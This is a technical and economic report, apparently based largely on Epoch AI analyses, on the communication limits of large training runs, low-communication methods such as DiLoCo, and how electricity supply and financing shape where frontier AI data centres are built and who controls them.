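Pretraining needs more memory per parameter than inference, because the chips also store gradients and the running averages that determine the size of each update. A common arrangement takes about 16 bytes per parameter, so one Rubin rack can hold only 1.3 trillion parameters. But the model can more easily be spread across racks in pretraining. Nobody is waiting for an individual token, so engineers can put different layers in different racks and keep all of them busy. They can also divide the running averages among the copies of the model. Ideally, a single layer and all its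 experts fit inside one rack. Google's 9,600-chip group has about 2 petabytes of memory, a hundred times as much as the Rubin rack, but a message may have to pass through many chips to cross it.

### Communication limits inside one cluster

In late 2024, when the largest known run had used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph asked how large a run could become before data movement slowed it down, even with every chip in one place. They modelled training as a stack of matrix multiplications, leaving out attention, and assumed a three-month run, 20 tokens of text per parameter and chips that never fail. In their main case, the cluster was made of eight-chip H100 servers, with NVLink connecting the chips inside each server and a slower network connecting the servers. A program then searched for the fastest combination of ways to divide the work.

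The study set the limit at the point where chips fell below 80% of the speed that a single chip can sustain alone. For H100s training dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, this happened at 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, or about 40 times the size of the Grok 4 run. The limit was higher for the older A100, at 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, because the H100 improved more in arithmetic speed than in memory and links. Past the limit, doubling the number of chips makes the run only about 60 to 70% faster.

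According to Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, extra chips stop helping at about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. A run of that size would train a model with 400 trillion parameters in 2 billion steps of 4 million tokens each. Finishing in three months would leave 4 milliseconds per step. But a model with 120 layers needs 480 sequential multiplications per step, and at 9 microseconds each, including the exchange between chips, these alone take about 4 milliseconds.

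Hardware has since raised the first of these limits, mainly because NVLink now joins 72 chips instead of eight. The network between racks has barely kept up with the chips. A Rubin chip has about 4.5 times the H100's network speed, and it does 16-bit arithmetic four times as fast and 8-bit arithmetic nearly nine times as fast. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimated that a cluster in which NVLink joined every H100 would raise the limit for dense models twentyfold, to 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The Rubin rack goes part of the way there. With the rack's figures, their simplified formula puts the bandwidth limit at about 8 × 10³¹ FLOP, by which point delays would already have slowed the run. That estimate is too high, because the formula treats the whole rack as one perfect chip.

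Larger batches may matter more than the new racks. In the simplified formula, the limit rises with the square of the batch size. The calculation assumed batches of 4 million tokens, but DeepSeek-V3 used up to 63 million, which would raise the limit for a dense model about 250-fold. Mixture-of-experts models gain less, because each expert processes only part of the batch. When Epoch AI tried a newer estimate by Zhang and colleagues, in which the critical batch size grows nearly as fast as the square root of the amount of training text, the limit rose from 2 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Bergsma and colleagues later found nearly the same rate of growth, so the higher figure now looks more likely than the original.

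Communication is therefore unlikely to stop the next few generations of frontier runs, but it does limit even a company with unlimited money and a single site. Delays between chips have improved more slowly than any other relevant hardware measure since 2017. The largest companies also have to link buildings and cities, as Microsoft does, and they gain from any method that needs less communication. Google DeepMind and Meta have published significant research on such methods, partly, according to Epoch AI, because they want to reuse older hardware and cope with failures. Small owners with slow connections can use the same research.

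## Training with little communication, and what it costs

Researchers had trained smaller models with only occasional synchronisation for years. *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023), short for distributed low-communication, adapted the idea to language models. Most later methods are variations on DiLoCo.

### One round of DiLoCo

Every node holds a complete copy of the model. At the start of a round, all M copies have the same parameters θ. The round has four steps.

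1. Each node trains alone for H steps on its own share of the text and ends with parameters θₘ.
2. Each node subtracts its new parameters from the old ones: Δₘ = θ − θₘ.
3. The nodes average these differences: Δ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_M) ÷ M.
4. The nodes update the shared parameters as if Δ were a gradient, and begin the next round from the result.

The update in the last step, called the outer update, uses momentum, a running total v of past changes:

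v ← μv + Δ

θ ← θ − η(Δ + μv)

Here μ determines how much of the past updates to keep (usually 0.9) and η determines how far to move. With μ = 0 and η = 1, the new parameters are the average of the nodes' parameters. Momentum makes the update larger in a direction the nodes repeatedly move in. Suppose a parameter starts the round at 1.00 and two nodes move it to 0.90 and 0.94, so Δ is 0.08. If v was 0.05 and η is 0.6, the update moves the parameter to about 0.88, further than either node moved it.

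Strictly speaking, Δ isn't the gradient of anything. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) admit in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* that theory does not fully justify the step. But Douillard and colleagues also tried plain averaging, and it performed poorly.

Each synchronisation moves as much data as before but happens only once every H steps. With 500 local steps between synchronisations, the time needed to synchronise DeepSeek-V3 would fall from 5,000 years to 10 years on a home connection, and from 32 years to 23 days on a 10 Gbps business line.

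Douillard and colleagues tested the method on a model with 150 million parameters. They trained it normally for 24,000 steps, then had eight nodes continue for 64,000 more, synchronising every 500. The model reached a perplexity of 15.02 (perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better). Ordinary training with the same amount of computation, but with batches eight times the usual size, reached 15.30. That was a rather weak baseline, because 4 million tokens is a very large batch for so small a model. Using the same amount of computation for eight times as many steps with normal batches lowered perplexity to 14.72, but took eight times as long. Synchronising every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9%.

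### Smaller messages and less waiting

DiLoCo cuts total traffic but leaves a burst at the end of each round, when the nodes stop training and exchange the whole model. Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) spread out this burst in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*. They divide the model into pieces, and the nodes exchange each piece once per round, at its own scheduled step. With 24 pieces and 24 local steps per round, for example, the nodes exchange one piece after every step, and peak traffic falls 24-fold.

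The nodes also keep training while a piece is in transit. A few steps later, they merge the averaged version, by then slightly out of date, into their own parameters. *LACCO* (Kopyshevskiy, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the loss of quality as negligible for delays of up to five steps. Streaming DiLoCo also sends each number in 4 bits instead of 32. Epoch AI puts the combined saving in communication at about 100-fold compared with ordinary training.

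SparseLoCo sends only the largest changes. Suppose a node may send one change in four, and its four parameters have moved by 0.9, 0.3, −0.2 and 0.1. It sends the 0.9 and stores the others. In the next round the parameters move by 0.1, 0.3, −0.1 and 0.1. The node adds these to what it stored, which gives 0.1, 0.6, −0.3 and 0.2, and sends the 0.6. Small changes that persist are therefore sent eventually, but late. Epoch AI calculates that sending a quarter of the changes at 4 bits each takes an eighth of the traffic of sending all of them at 8 bits. Covenant-72B, a large run with many contributors, uses SparseLoCo.

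These savings still leave the nodes dependent on one another. Hewa Koneputugodage, Ajanthan and colleagues at the company Pluralis point out in *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) that the slowest link sets the pace of a standard DiLoCo exchange, and that a single failed link can abort it. They let nodes average with a random partner instead of with everyone, so a missed exchange only leaves the copies a little further apart. Kopyshevskiy and colleagues keep the copies in exact agreement but alternate between two sets of parameters, training one while the changes to the other are in transit. In tests with up to 16 nodes and 500 million parameters, their method reached the lowest loss among those that carry out the whole exchange during computation.

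Decoupled DiLoCo removes the waiting. The Decoupled DiLoCo Team (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, describe a system in which each node trains at its own speed while a central program, the syncer, keeps the shared model. When a piece is due, the syncer collects it from the nodes that have reported, performs the outer update and sends out the result. It needs reports from only a minimum number of nodes, which can be as low as one. It weights each node's contribution by

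tokens × (tokens ÷ steps),

counting from the last time that node received the piece. A node therefore counts for more if it has processed more text, and more again if it did so in fewer, larger steps.

Moving on without the slow nodes can make the model worse. The team trained a model with 2 billion parameters on eight nodes, using two generations of Google's TPU chips that ran at different speeds. When the syncer waited for all eight nodes, 84% of the chips' time went into useful training, and the model averaged 54.4 on text benchmarks and 37.6 on vision benchmarks. When it waited for only one, the chips were never idle, but the scores fell to 51.4 and 25.7. The team then used the syncer's spare time for a short grace period in which more nodes could report. The scores rose to 55.3 and 37.0, and the chips were still never idle.

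### Tests between distant sites

The best evidence that this works over real distances comes from Google. In April 2026, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reported that Google DeepMind trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, with only 2 to 5 Gbps between them. Companies can get this much bandwidth from their data centres' existing internet connections, without laying new fibre. Training was more than 20 times as fast as with conventional synchronisation.

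Douillard also gives a modelled comparison for eight data centres, in which ordinary training needs 198 Gbps and Decoupled DiLoCo needs 0.84 Gbps, or about 1/240 as much. The benchmark averages are real measurements: 64.1% for Decoupled DiLoCo and 64.4% for ordinary training. They probably don't describe the four-region model, though, because the team's published scores for a 5-billion-parameter model average to almost the same figures. (Google also simulated frequent chip failures, where independent nodes have a further advantage.)

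The same system can use chips that are free for only part of a run. The Decoupled DiLoCo Team trained a 2-billion-parameter model on four nodes and added twelve more for half of the arithmetic. Doing half the work at four times the normal speed should take 62.5% of the time needed with four nodes alone, and the run took 62%. Ordinary training with the same extra chips took 80%, partly because it has to pause and reorganise whenever chips join. Google owned all the extra chips and could add or remove them whenever it chose.

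A company with good fibre between its sites may not need low-communication training. NVIDIA trained a 340-billion-parameter model on 3,072 chips, half in Chicago and half about 1,000 kilometres away in Ashburn, Virginia. The two sites synchronised their gradients at every step. The chips within each site first added up their gradients, then the sites exchanged the totals in chunks while computation continued. A round trip between the sites took 21 milliseconds, yet the run kept over 96% of the speed of the same number of chips at one site. The chips' utilisation fell from 51% to 49%.

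The evidence for larger models on slow links is more limited. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 418*, describes DiLoCoX, whose developers partly trained a 107-billion-parameter model while software limited the links between nodes to 1 Gbps. They reported a 357-fold speed-up over ordinary synchronisation on the same links. This suggests that training at that scale can progress over connections that many businesses already have, though a partial run on an emulated network is weak evidence of the quality of a finished frontier model.

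### The penalty for many nodes

All of these tests used few nodes. Charles and colleagues measured how loss changes as the number grows. They trained models of up to 2.4 billion parameters with one, two, four and eight nodes, tuning the settings separately for each case. They kept the total training text and arithmetic the same and synchronised the nodes every 30 steps. They then used formulas fitted to these results to choose the settings for larger models. The table gives the difference in loss from ordinary training.

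| Parameters | 2 nodes | 4 nodes | 8 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |

At the larger model sizes, training with DiLoCo on two nodes does not raise the loss. With just one node, DiLoCo does better than ordinary training, because the outer momentum helps by itself. Using more nodes does raise the loss, and a 1% difference in loss corresponds to a much larger difference in compute, because loss falls so slowly as compute grows. Epoch AI calculates from these results that going from one node to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the compute, so the developer needs 1.5 times as much compute to reach the same loss.

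Epoch AI then extrapolates to 10,000 nodes and gets a penalty of about six. The number follows if every eightfold increase in nodes costs another factor of 1.5, since 10,000 is 8 to the power 4.43, and 1.5 to the power 4.43 is 6.0. The formula that Charles and colleagues fitted to all their results is less favourable:

L = 19.2 × N^(−0.0985) × M^(0.0116),

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and M the number of nodes. They used 20 tokens per parameter, so compute grows with N². To keep the loss constant, compute then has to grow as M^(0.236). That makes the penalty 1.6 for eight nodes and almost 9 for 10,000.

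With four nodes, the penalty stopped shrinking at the largest model sizes, so the table doesn't establish that it will vanish for frontier models. Charles and colleagues emphasise that DiLoCo improves with scale, but the losses they report give a gap of 0.26% for 2.4 billion parameters, 0.27% for 4 billion and 0.29% for 10 billion. Their separate fits for ordinary training and for four nodes had predicted that four nodes would have the lower loss by then. Less careful tuning of the two largest models may explain part of this.

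Newer measurements with more nodes show a larger penalty than the extrapolation predicts. Horoi, Thérien and colleagues (2026) tested up to 128 nodes in *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* With 64 nodes, DiLoCo trained a 512-million-parameter model to a loss of 2.863. Ordinary training reached nearly the same loss, 2.881, with a 178-million-parameter model and about an eighth of the compute. Dividing the run among 64 nodes therefore wasted most of an eightfold increase in compute, while the rule of 1.5 per eightfold increase in nodes predicts a penalty of only 2.25 times.

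One likely reason is that each node's share of the batch becomes tiny. When training their smaller model, Horoi and colleagues divided batches of about 524,000 tokens among up to 128 nodes, which left each node with as few as two passages of text per step. Each node then follows a very noisy gradient for 30 steps before the other nodes' updates can correct it.

Better ways of combining the nodes' work would reduce the penalty. Horoi and colleagues propose IsoLoCo, which prevents a few dominant directions in the averaged change from drowning out the rest. For the larger model on 64 nodes, it lowered the loss from 2.863 to 2.716. Judging by the two ordinary runs, that cuts the penalty from about seven to about two. But the loss still rose each time the number of nodes doubled.

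### 300,000 chips among 37,500 owners

If the 300,000 H100-equivalents of a leading data centre belonged to 37,500 people, each with one server of eight chips, the servers could together perform 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, at 3.5 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second per chip. That is nearly twice the Grok 4 run. If each server were a DiLoCo node, the rule of a 1.5-fold penalty for each eightfold increase in nodes would give a total penalty of 7.8. The pool would then do the work of about 38,000 chips at a single site.

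Even this assumes that every server can hold the model. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a server with eight has 640. At 16 bytes per parameter, it can train a model of at most 40 billion parameters. A model of that size could not make good use of so much compute, because the owners would have to train it on 3,800 trillion tokens, about 250 times as much text as DeepSeek-V3 used.

To train a model as large as DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, at least 17 owners would have to divide its layers among themselves and act as one node. That leaves about 2,200 nodes, which reduces the penalty, but the owners in each group then have to exchange a lot of data. If each token uses 40 billion of the parameters, a group processes roughly 200,000 tokens a second. At 10,000 16-bit numbers per token, every owner has to send data at more than 30 Gbps.

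Pluralis has a method that compresses this traffic up to 100-fold, and Epoch AI reports that the company used it to train an 8-billion-parameter model. If it worked as well at 671 billion parameters, a 10 Gbps business line would be enough, but a 60 Mbps home upload would not. Larger models have an advantage because widening a model increases the computation faster than the traffic between layers.

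The table compares these arrangements with a firm that has its chips at ten sites.

| Division of 300,000 chips | Penalty at 1.5 per eightfold increase | Penalty from the fitted formula | Equivalent chips at one site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 sites of 30,000 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 174,000–191,000 |
| 2,200 groups of 17 owners | 4.5 | 6.1 | 49,000–67,000 |
| 37,500 separate owners | 7.8 | 11.9 | 25,000–38,000 |

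Only the first row is close to measured results, since the experiments of Charles and colleagues stopped at eight nodes. The other rows extrapolate far beyond the 128 nodes that Horoi and colleagues used, and every row applies results from small models to a frontier model. The true penalties could be smaller than the table shows, because larger models tolerate division better and IsoLoCo or its successors may help. They could also be larger, because at 64 nodes the measured penalty was already about three times what the rule predicts. The table leaves out slow links, mismatched chips and owners who switch off their servers.

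Epoch AI considers a sixfold penalty serious but not fatal, because a pool can train for longer or add more chips. But adding chips from small owners raises the penalty further. The rule implies that the pool would need 3.8 million chips from about 480,000 owners to match 300,000 chips at one site. That is roughly a quarter of the world's AI computing power in late 2025.

The firm in the first row can avoid most of its penalty. If it has enough fibre, it can synchronise at every step, as NVIDIA did between two sites with a penalty of about 4%. If it doesn't, DiLoCo still leaves it with more than half of its computing power. Each of its sites can hold the entire model, and it can choose matching chips and control when they run. Low-communication training therefore helps a firm with a few large sites far more than it helps thousands of small owners, who would lose over three-quarters of their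 computing power even if all their links worked perfectly.

### Why reinforcement learning tolerates slow links

Small owners have better prospects in reinforcement learning, because the machines that generate answers send back only text. A server that writes 5,000 tokens a second, at 32 bits per token, needs 0.16 Mbps of upload bandwidth, and a home connection provides nearly 400 times that. If the same server trained a model with 40 billion parameters using DiLoCo, each synchronisation would take up the home connection's full upload bandwidth for an hour and a half, even at 4 bits per parameter.

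Updated parameters have to travel the other way, which takes about eight and a half minutes on a 1 Gbps download for a model with 32 billion parameters at 16 bits each. The server can keep writing answers with the old parameters during the download. An answer from a slightly older model is still a real attempt at the problem and can be scored just as well. A gradient from an older model is harder to use, because it gives the best direction from parameters the model no longer has. Answers also become less useful if the delay grows too long, because they stop resembling what the current model would write.

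Pluralis' *RL Post-Training on Macs* describes a system that relies on this tolerance. Home computers generate the answers, some of them an ocean away from the machines that do the training. The Macs join and leave during the run, and their connections sometimes stall without warning. Since they don't have to exchange anything with each other, a stalled Mac doesn't delay the others.

The training itself happens in one central cluster, which Pluralis calls "the one source of truth for the weights". The owners of the Macs supply computing power, but the operator of the cluster decides which problems to set, how to score the answers and when to stop. The operator must also send every participant a full copy of the model. A laboratory that wants to keep its weights secret would be reluctant to send them to thousands of strangers, and could generate the answers at its own smaller sites instead.

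## Electricity: why sites spread out while owners do not

A company with several large sites can train one model across them at little extra cost. The main reason to do so is electricity. A frontier cluster now draws as much power as a city, and few places can supply that much to one customer soon.

### The largest sites in late 2026

Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest AI data centre, has 1,246 megawatts (MW) of electrical capacity for its computing hardware. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average.

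| Site | Owner | Users | IT power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 MW | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 MW | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft (likely) | 636 MW | 769,000 |

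Cooling and other equipment add 20 to 50% to these figures. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) projects larger sites, with 2,263 MW for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin by 2028, 1,925 MW for New Carlisle and 1,750 MW for a Stargate site in New Mexico. Epoch AI bases its estimates partly on satellite images of cooling equipment, and about four in five fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order of the sites is less certain than the table suggests.

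According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Even so, most AI chips are at other sites. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that the 60-odd sites Epoch AI tracked in July had about 27% of the world's AI computing power. On those figures, Colossus 2 has about 3%.

### How a site gets its power

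A developer who wants grid power first tells the local utility or grid operator how much the site needs and when. Engineers then study whether the existing lines, transformers and power plants could serve the site in the hour of highest demand, and what the utility would have to add. The developer and the utility sign contracts for the electricity and the upgrades, which the utility then builds.

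Epoch AI estimates that a request for 200 MW or more takes over 55 months to process. A frontier run at a single site would need that much power. Pilz and colleagues report that the original Colossus cluster needed 300 MW for 200,000 chips, which is 1.5 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, the 165,000 H100s that could complete a run of Grok 4's size in 100 days would need about 250 MW.

Construction is much faster than the queue. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives a range of 1 to 3.6 years from breaking ground to one gigawatt (GW), or 1,000 MW. If the largest site kept doubling every seven months, it would grow about 230-fold in 55 months, so a company that waited in the queue would fall too far behind to compete.

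American regulators are trying to shorten the wait. In June 2026, FERC, the federal agency that oversees interstate electricity markets, ordered six regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules for large customers. One of them, PJM, whose territory runs from New Jersey to Illinois, had planned to cut supply to large customers that didn't bring matching new generation. FERC rejected most of that plan in October, according to Howland's *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan* (2026). It considered the rejected part an intrusion on the states' powers and apparently discriminatory. Howland's *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (2026) reports that PJM proposed the following month to study large customers and new power plants together in a one-year review. A quicker study would help, but the utility would still have to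 build the lines.

Utilities also worry that the customer won't be able to pay. Lines and power plants last for decades, but AI companies change their plans within months. OpenAI, for example, recently dropped an expansion at Abilene, and Microsoft took over the adjacent site. If a customer leaves or goes bankrupt, the utility's other customers may have to pay for the upgrades. Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* explains that FERC wants the grid operators to prevent this, including through financial security and credit requirements. In some of the June orders, FERC objected to the lack of a standard agreement for recovering these costs and suggested basing one on the number of megawatts a customer requests.

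These terms favour customers with strong finances. Epoch AI thinks utilities' fear of default is probably one reason OpenAI and Anthropic have relied on larger technology companies to build their data centres. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that some of Anthropic's power terms now run for 20 years, four times as long as its chip leases. A cooperative of small chip owners would struggle to persuade a utility that it would still be paying in 20 years.

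### Gas plants on site

Developers who can't wait for a grid connection build their own power plants. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) counts 177 GW of planned gas capacity dedicated to data centres, almost nine times what the 99 sites in Epoch AI's data can draw today, though developers probably won't build all of it. In 2025, Epoch AI knew of no plans for an AI data centre to generate more than one gigawatt off the grid. By April 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) listed two, a 2 GW site in Texas and a 2.2 GW site in New Mexico, both with their own gas-fired grids.

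Gas generators cost much less than the chips they power. Anthropic took over orders for 1.7 GW of them for $3.4 billion, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *Anthropic buys $3.4bn of gas generators, FT reports* (Stan, 2026). That is $2 billion per gigawatt, excluding fuel and pipelines. The servers for a gigawatt cost about $15 billion, based on Epoch AI's price figures. A company that can afford the servers can usually afford the generators too, and may prefer buying them to waiting several years for a grid connection.

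### A 10-gigawatt run over 23 sites

A company can also go where the grid already has power to spare. Grid companies build for peak demand, so some gas plants sit idle for most of the year. The Rock Springs plant in Maryland produces about 2% of what it could. Epoch AI picked 23 such plants in the eastern United States, each with roughly 300 to 800 MW to spare, and designed a training run that uses a data centre beside each one.

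Ten gigawatts would supply about 51,000 racks of 72 chips each, or 3.7 million chips. At 30% utilisation, they would perform about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days, a hundred times as much as the Grok 4 run. Epoch AI imagines using them to train a model on 2,000 trillion tokens of text. The model would have 72 trillion parameters and use 4 trillion of them for each token. Each site would hold the whole model and process a share of every batch in proportion to its number of chips. The sites would synchronise at every step, so the design doesn't need low-communication methods.

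The batch size determines how often the sites have to synchronise. Epoch AI extrapolates a critical batch size of 1.1 billion tokens from the work of Bergsma and colleagues. At that size, the run takes about 1.8 million steps of 4.8 seconds each. Each synchronisation has to finish in about a quarter of a second to add no more than 5% to the training time.

The 23 sites form a ring of fibre 4,800 km long, which light takes 24 milliseconds to travel around. Sending the gradients takes longer. At 16 bits per parameter, they come to about 1.15 petabits (a petabit is a million gigabits). Data travels around the ring in both directions at once, so each link carries roughly that amount each way. At 6 petabits per second, this takes about 190 milliseconds, which brings the total to some 220 milliseconds. Even if the chips did nothing during the exchange, a 100-day run would grow by less than five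 days. In practice, they could begin sending the gradients of the last layers while still computing the rest.

Six petabits per second is 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable, but it is cheap to carry on land. About 120 pairs of fibre can carry it, and most of the expense is digging the trench.

| Part of the system | Cost |
|---|---|
| Laying 4,800 km of fibre, with materials | $290 million |
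| Optical switches at 23 sites | $120 million |
| Data-centre buildings | $90 billion |
| Racks of chips | $150 billion |

Epoch AI estimates that the network costs $410 million, which is less than 0.5% of the cost of the buildings and less than 0.2% of the total cost. Even if the true figure were ten times as high, it would hardly affect the decision to build.

The supply of electricity is the weaker part of the plan. The 23 plants have 10,031 MW of spare capacity in total, so the design uses practically all of it. Epoch AI doubts that these particular plants would supply so much, and offers them as an indication of what companies could find nearby. The plants are also idle only while demand is low. In July 2026, PJM's auction for future generating capacity fell 6,831 MW short of its reliability requirement, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* (2026). This suggests that the region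 will need its idle plants on the hottest and coldest days, so the data centres would have to cut back then. The loss of computing might be small. Epoch AI cites an estimate by Norris and colleagues that the American grid could serve 76 GW of new data centres if they throttled their chips for about 22 hours a year. A training run spread over many sites can also shift work from a region with a shortage to one without.

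### Why a firm would still choose one campus

Epoch AI nevertheless expects companies to prefer a single large campus where they can get the power. Long links between sites can also fail during a run, and engineers have to coordinate scheduling, synchronisation and saved copies of the model across all the sites. The company also has to get permits from many local governments, find skilled workers in each place, and get permission to lay fibre across state lines.

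A single campus is also less risky if training methods change. Any method that works across 23 sites also works at one, but a new method might need too much communication to work across 23. A company that spread out its sites might not discover this until it had spent $240 billion on buildings and chips.

No grid in the United States is ready to deliver 10 GW to one site. The country's strongest transmission lines carry only 6 to 7 GW over long distances, and a large cluster can change its power draw by hundreds of megawatts, which is difficult for the grid operator to manage. Utilities may also prefer several smaller contracts, because it is easier to find a new customer for 300 MW than for 10 GW. Epoch AI concluded in 2025 that companies would build single sites of up to about a gigawatt, and would spread clusters of more than 10 GW over sites of a few hundred megawatts to a few gigawatts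 each.

### What firms are doing

So far the companies are both pushing single sites past one gigawatt and connecting sites to each other. Microsoft has linked its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta. The Wisconsin site has only 369 MW of IT power at present, but the two together have about 1,005 MW, nearly as much as New Carlisle, and Microsoft didn't have to draw all of it from one grid.

Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings. Epoch AI suspects it used two to four, drawing perhaps 40 MW in total, which is far easier than training across a 4,800 km ring. Google's newer sites would suit a larger run. Its data centres at Omaha, Papillion, Lincoln and Council Bluffs, which are close together in Nebraska and Iowa, had about 510,000 H100-equivalents in total by Epoch AI's figures for mid-2026. None of the four would rank among the largest sites alone, but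 a fast network could make them one of the largest clusters in the world.

Equipment makers now sell networks for this purpose. *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026) describes "scale-across" networking, which Google, Cisco and Marvell are pursuing, as a response to limits on what a single data centre can power and cool. Smaller firms can buy or build such links too. *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports on a company that joins two data centres 83 km apart with 12 strands of fibre and rents them out as one cluster. The company advertises a speed of 136,000 Gbps and a round trip of 0.9 milliseconds. Two sites training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 could exchange their gradients over that link in at most a third of a second, even if the advertised speed counts both directions. The link would therefore be fast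 enough for ordinary training, in which the sites exchange gradients at every step, provided that both had enough chips and power.

Local opposition gives firms another reason to have more than one site. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that voters sided with limits on data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on 3 November 2026. They approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, including five full bans and twelve partial ones. Eleven of those bans were in Ohio, where Epoch AI tracks seven large AI sites. In *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, Betz (2026) attributes the results across ten states to concern about electricity bills and local control.

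A ban on new construction hurts a small developer more than a large one. A firm with one project loses its only project if the town votes against it, whereas Amazon has many other sites. Cleanview's *Amazon's Power Playbook* (2026) counts 149 Amazon campuses in the United States and new projects in 16 states. Bans may even help incumbents, because they make a site that already has permits and power harder to copy.

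### Whether small owners have an advantage in power

Small loads avoid the worst delays. The US energy secretary's 2025 proposal for faster connections covered customers of 20 MW or more, and 20 MW can run about 13,000 H100s at 1.5 kilowatts per chip. Thirteen owners just below that size could together power the 165,000 H100s of a Grok 4-sized run without any of them requesting 200 MW. A single server with eight H100s draws about 12 kilowatts with its cooling, as much as ten average American homes. Many houses have a large enough connection for one, although the owner would have to remove as much heat as eight space heaters produce, and a few such servers on one street could overload the local transformer.

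But small owners pay more for power. American households pay about 18 cents per kilowatt-hour on average, and industrial customers about 9 cents. Pilz and colleagues put the hardware cost of Colossus at $7 billion, or $35,000 per chip including its share of the servers and network. Spread over four years, that is $8,750 per chip each year. The same calculation is possible for current hardware using Epoch AI's figures for a newer rack, which has 72 chips, costs $3 million and draws 196 kilowatts.

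| Yearly cost per chip at full power | H100 | Chip in a 72-chip rack |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware, over four years | $8,750 | $10,400 |
| Electricity at 9 cents | $1,180 | $2,150 |
| Electricity at 18 cents | $2,370 | $4,290 |
| Extra total cost at the household price | 12% | 17% |

A 12% handicap is unpleasant but bearable. Large sites run at 60 to 80% of capacity on average, which would narrow the gap. Household owners with cheap solar power or a use for the heat could do better still. An early start can also make up for the extra electricity cost, which for an H100 is about $4,700 over four years, or as much as six and a half months of the chip's hardware cost. The household owner comes out ahead if a rival's chips sit idle for longer than that while waiting for a connection.

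Newer hardware makes this harder, because chips that use more power for each dollar of their price widen the gap, and no household can plug in a rack that draws 196 kilowatts. Training over slow links would also waste most of the computing power of thousands of household servers, and no saving on electricity could make up for that.

A small site gets a quick grid connection because of its size, whoever owns it. Amazon or Microsoft can rent twenty sites of 20 MW as readily as twenty separate owners can rent one each, and then link them with its own fibre. It can also buy generators, offer a utility twenty years of payments, and move to another state when voters reject a project.

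Scarce power therefore spreads chips across more sites but has much less effect on who owns or controls them. For Stargate, for example, OpenAI's partners are building at seven sites in five states, using four mixes of grid power, gas, wind and solar. Oracle or SoftBank will own the hardware at each site, and all seven will run OpenAI's work.

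## Money: what a large cluster costs and who can finance it

Firms with enough money can get around the shortage of electricity, but few have enough to build a frontier data centre. Epoch AI puts the typical cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware.

### The price of a gigawatt

The hardware figure of $30 billion per gigawatt is twice the $15 billion for servers in Epoch AI's design for a training run over 23 sites. Epoch AI's figure is per gigawatt of power for the whole site, and only about three-quarters of that power reaches the computers. A full gigawatt for the servers would power about 6,800 racks of 72 chips, which cost $20 billion at $3 million per rack. The remaining $10 billion covers the network and other equipment, along with any underestimate of the rack price.

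To compare these purchases with a yearly electricity bill, Epoch AI multiplies their prices by a capital recovery factor, the share of the price the owner must earn back each year to replace the equipment and pay for the money tied up in it. The factor is 0.24 for servers and networks and 0.13 for buildings, which last longer. For electricity, Epoch AI assumes that the site runs at 71% of full power, that cooling and other overheads use another 14%, and that electricity costs 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour.

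| Part of a 1 GW site | Purchase | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Racks of chips | $20 billion | $4.8 billion |
| Network and other computing hardware | $10 billion | $2.4 billion |
| Buildings, cooling, electrical equipment and land | $14 billion | $1.8 billion |
| Electricity | – | $0.6 billion |

Electricity is only about 6% of the $9.6 billion total. Epoch AI's own model uses somewhat lower prices and gives $8.5 billion a year, even including staff, upkeep and taxes. The yearly cost depends heavily on how long the chips last. It rises to about $13 billion if the owner has to replace them after three years, and falls to $7 billion if they last seven.

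Other estimates range from $35 billion per gigawatt, by the brokerage Bernstein, to $60 billion, by NVIDIA, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). Bernstein suspected that NVIDIA had later, more expensive chips in mind. Foxconn, which assembles AI servers, has since put the figure at $47 billion for NVIDIA's Vera Rubin generation. Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* reports that this includes 3,557 racks at about $9.1 million each, which is more than two-thirds of the total.

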